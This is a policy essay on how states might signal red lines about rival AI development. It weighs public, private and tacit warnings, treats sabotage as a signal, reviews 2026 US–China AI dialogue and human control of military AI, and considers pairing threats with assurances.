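| General statement, detailed internal rules | "We will not live at the mercy of another country's AI" | Arden's own officials, and any spies among them | Almost nobody, since outsiders do not know the rule |
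| Private warning | A letter naming a site, a number of chips and a date | Brenna's leaders | The president, in Brenna's eyes, and at home if the letter leaks |
| Limit learned through conduct | Arden sabotages one kind of project and leaves the others alone | Nobody for certain | Nobody at home, though Brenna may test the limit further |

### A clear trigger and an open response

In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter said the United States would treat an attempt by "any outside force" to gain control of the Persian Gulf region as an assault on its vital interests and repel it "by any means necessary, including military force". The United States had few forces near the Gulf at the time, so the open wording let Carter make the threat before he had settled how to carry it out. The Soviet Union never moved on the Gulf, though it may never have planned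 to. The trigger turned out to have a gap because Iraq was already inside the region. Read literally, its 1990 invasion of Kuwait was not an attempt by an outside force, but President Bush went to war anyway.

Leaving the response open is useful for AI mainly because a leader can then fit it to the quality of the evidence, which will often be poor. If satellites showed digging beside a Brennan data centre, Arden could begin by asking for an inspection or restricting exports, and resort to sabotage only if it found stronger proof. A president who had promised an air strike would have to launch it on weak evidence or break her promise.

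The rival's most likely mistake is to expect the mildest response and plan for it. Brenna might decide that an underground site was worth losing some imports. Arden could make this less likely by announcing a minimum penalty, such as a complete ban on chip sales, and leaving the maximum unspecified.

### General words in public, rules in private

American nuclear policy has long combined a vague public line with more specific secret instructions. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners, but it did not define those circumstances. Presidents also give the armed forces far more detailed classified guidance so that officers can plan.

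Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret rules match the public statement. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. The public believed only the president could give the order, and historians obtained the documents about forty years later. A Soviet planner who trusted the public version might have thought killing the president would prevent retaliation.

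An American deterrence strategy for AI could take the same form. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda published in July, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important task in the field, though not among the ten most cost-effective. More than twenty specialists from industry, government and research helped to choose and rank the tasks. The proposed strategy is meant to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, not to stop a rival's progress.

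A general statement about attacks on American data centres would be fairly easy to understand, because everyone knows roughly what an attack is. But foreign officials would have to guess what a general statement about a rival's "unacceptable" progress meant, and hopeful ministers would interpret it differently from frightened generals. A government that made both statements would also be threatening to sabotage its rivals while promising to punish the same kind of sabotage against itself.

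Internal rules would still be worth writing. They would settle in advance the argument over definitions that divided participants in RAND's exercises, and they could specify who decides and on what evidence. A rival also cannot fake signs of compliance if it does not know which ones the other side is watching.

### A precise warning in private

In September 2022, as Russian forces retreated in north-eastern Ukraine and Vladimir Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said on television that any nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences for Russia". He added that American officials had privately told Moscow in more detail what this meant. A few days earlier, the Washington Post had reported that the private messages were deliberately vague about the consequences. The two accounts may describe different messages, but nobody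 outside the two governments can check. In November the director of the CIA, William Burns, repeated the warning in person to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The warnings may have helped, but the Russian front also stabilised that winter, and China and India had made their disapproval clear. It is unclear whether the warnings count as purely private, because Sullivan announced that they existed, which put some of Biden's reputation behind the threat without publishing its terms.

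Private messages suit AI because they have room for technical detail that would mean nothing to the public, and because a rival can comply without seeming to give in. But the more precise the message, the more it reveals. If Arden's letter specified 400,000 chips and a start date in March, Brenna would know that Arden had an informant and might soon find him. The warning also has to reach the people who can obey it. Brenna's ministers would have to tell the laboratory's managers, who may work for a private company, and each person told might leak it.

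Brenna could also misread the secrecy as a sign that the leader making the threat isn't fully committed, because voters who never heard the threat wouldn't notice if she dropped it.

### A limit learned through conduct

In 1976 Syria was preparing to send its army into Lebanon's civil war. Israel did not want Syrian troops near its border but could tolerate them elsewhere in Lebanon. The two governments signed nothing. American diplomats carried messages between them, and by most accounts Israel's conditions were that Syrian troops stay out of southern Lebanon, bring in no anti-aircraft missiles and make no air attacks on ground targets. Some accounts put the southern limit at the Litani River and others put it further north.

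The two sides therefore had to learn much of the limit, though not all of it, from each other's conduct. Early in 1977 Syrian troops moved close to the southern town of Nabatieh. Israel objected through Washington, and the troops withdrew. In April 1981 Syria used helicopters against a Christian militia near the town of Zahle, and Israeli jets shot down two of them. The next day Syria began moving anti-aircraft missiles into the Bekaa Valley. Israel regarded the missiles as a breach of the understanding, while Syria could say the same of the attack on its helicopters. American mediation prevented a war that spring, but Israel destroyed the missile batteries when it invaded Lebanon in June 1982.

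The arrangement lasted about five years under unusually favourable conditions. Each side could see the other's troops, the terrain stayed the same, and a third government carried messages. AI development offers little of this. Covert sabotage leaves the victim unsure who attacked and why, and the technology changes so quickly that a rival may learn where the limit was only after it has become irrelevant.

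A tacit limit on what states do to each other's AI programs seems more plausible than one on how far those programs may advance. Governments spy on foreign AI companies, and there is no public evidence that the United States or China has destroyed the other's data centres. If this pattern continued for years, "steal but don't break" could become a custom. It is simple in the way Schelling thought "no gas" was, and the victim could usually tell when a rival had violated it.

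### Whether sabotage can carry a message

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a sequence that moves from loosely worded limits to talks to early sabotage, and that would use several of these forms in turn. They describe early sabotage as a worst case, for when all other communication has failed.

The target of an attack can reveal something about what triggered it. Suppose Brenna has four large computing sites and runs automated research at only one. Its leaders think it equally likely that Arden objects to automated research and that Arden wants to damage Brenna's AI industry in general. In the first case Arden would certainly attack the automated site, and in the second it would pick one of the four at random. One attack on the automated site should then raise their confidence in the first explanation from 50 to 80 percent, and a second attack there should raise it to 94 percent.

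But Brenna might also suspect that Arden is preparing for war and wants to cripple Brenna's most valuable site first. Every attack on the site would fit that explanation equally well. The attacks would therefore clarify Arden's objection only by adding to Brenna's grievances, and they would never quite remove the most dangerous misunderstanding. Arden could have explained its objection in a letter in January without damaging anything.

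The Lebanese case supports the same conclusion. Syria pulled back in 1977 after Israel objected in words, but brought in missiles in 1981 after Israel shot down its helicopters. Two incidents are weak evidence, and Syria had more at stake in the 1981 fighting around Zahle. Still, a government can comply with a quiet message without looking weak, but may feel it has to respond when it has just lost aircraft.

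Sabotage is better evidence that Arden is willing and able to act than of what would trigger it to act. A rival that doubts Arden would act at all will learn something from a wrecked cooling system, if it finds out who was responsible. But without a message explaining why Arden attacked, sabotage, as the last step of the sequence, mostly escalates the conflict.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

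The talks this sequence requires have started, though on other subjects. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI. Both countries worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are about AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. China's foreign ministry calls them an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence.

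The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, suggested they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

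Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece).

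By early December, there appeared to be no report of a formal round of the dialogue. Neither government has publicly used the contacts to tell the other which AI developments it would treat as a threat. A government whose AI system had gone wrong could still use the channel to say so before the other side mistook the damage for an attack.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises more specific limits that two experts proposed shortly before the September summit. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear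 weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which either side could use to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The existing hotline is a poor precedent, because Chinese officials did not take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Beijing can take days to agree on a reply. Two automated cyber systems could do each other a lot of damage in that time.

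Neither government has endorsed these proposals. They build on the principle Biden and Xi accepted in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Why limits on use are easier to agree

All of these limits concern how a state uses AI. For several reasons, governments find it harder to discuss red lines on what a rival's AI program builds.

A limit on how AI is used does little to slow a country in the race to develop it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead. That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while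 Beijing suspects that the United States uses technology controls to preserve its dominance. Each government would therefore see a limit on development as a plan to keep it behind the other.

A state also has its own reasons to obey some limits on how it uses AI. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval, so he has good reason to keep a person in charge even if his rival cheats. But if one country stopped its AI research at an agreed level and the other secretly continued, the first might lose everything it had feared losing.

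Limits on use still have drawbacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. A commander who waits for human approval gives up some of that speed. Outsiders also cannot easily check that the approval is real, which is the same problem as with the two hundred researchers in Brenna's laboratory. But governments can tolerate a vague, unverified promise about nuclear decisions more easily than one about research that might put them at a rival's mercy.

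These limits were also easy to agree on because they do little to address the fear behind MAIM. A country that had built superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals and still respect the Shenzhen understanding by keeping a general in charge of every attack.

### Pairing a threat with an assurance

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. They want to lower the risk that a frightened government starts a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could build such trust deliberately.

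A promise made today has to hold when its maker is vastly stronger, and by then a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial. Leaders are also replaced, and power may change those who remain. Audience costs offer little help, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gains by it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country that had lost its independence would have few chances to do so. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. More speculative options would make an attack difficult or impossible, whatever later leaders wanted.

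Their best argument is that an assurance need not be perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brenna would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent risk of Arden destroying it with AI. Brenna sees a 50 percent chance each that AI can make a state dominant enough to do this, that Arden would reach such dominance first, and that Arden would then use it, so the combined risk is 12.5 percent. If Arden's assurances lower the chance of use to 20 percent, the risk falls to 5 percent and Brenna does not attack. If Brenna had been certain that dominance was possible and that Arden would reach it first, the same assurances would have cut the risk only from 50 to 20 percent, and Brenna would still attack.

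Patell and Guest argue for assurances in general. The reason to attach them to a threat comes from Schelling, who pointed out that a target has no reason to comply if it will suffer anyway. In the earlier example with a line declared at 60, the rival lost 40 by stopping. If it would lose 70 in an attack, and thinks an attack is 80 percent likely if it crosses the line and 30 percent likely even if it stops, crossing adds only 35 (half of 70) to its expected loss from attack, so it carries on. If an assurance lowers the chance of attack after stopping to 10 percent, crossing adds 49 and the rival stops, even though Arden has not threatened a worse attack.

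In an AI rivalry, Arden would have to assure Brenna that it would not sabotage laboratories that stayed below the line, and that it would not use its own AI to destroy a rival that had obeyed. If Arden offered only the first assurance, Brenna would be accepting a permanent disadvantage in return for being left alone for now. The experiments on broken promises also suggest that a president suffers less politically for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat, so Arden would need to do more than give a speech. It could start by accepting the same limit at home and letting Brenna's inspectors check that it complied.

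American policy towards China already pairs reassurance with a condition, though not over AI. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in early December that the United States sought neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officials in Beijing could hear this condition, which may sound modest to Washington, as a demand that China stay weaker for good. If they extended it to AI, they would have reason to doubt that any level of Chinese progress was safe.
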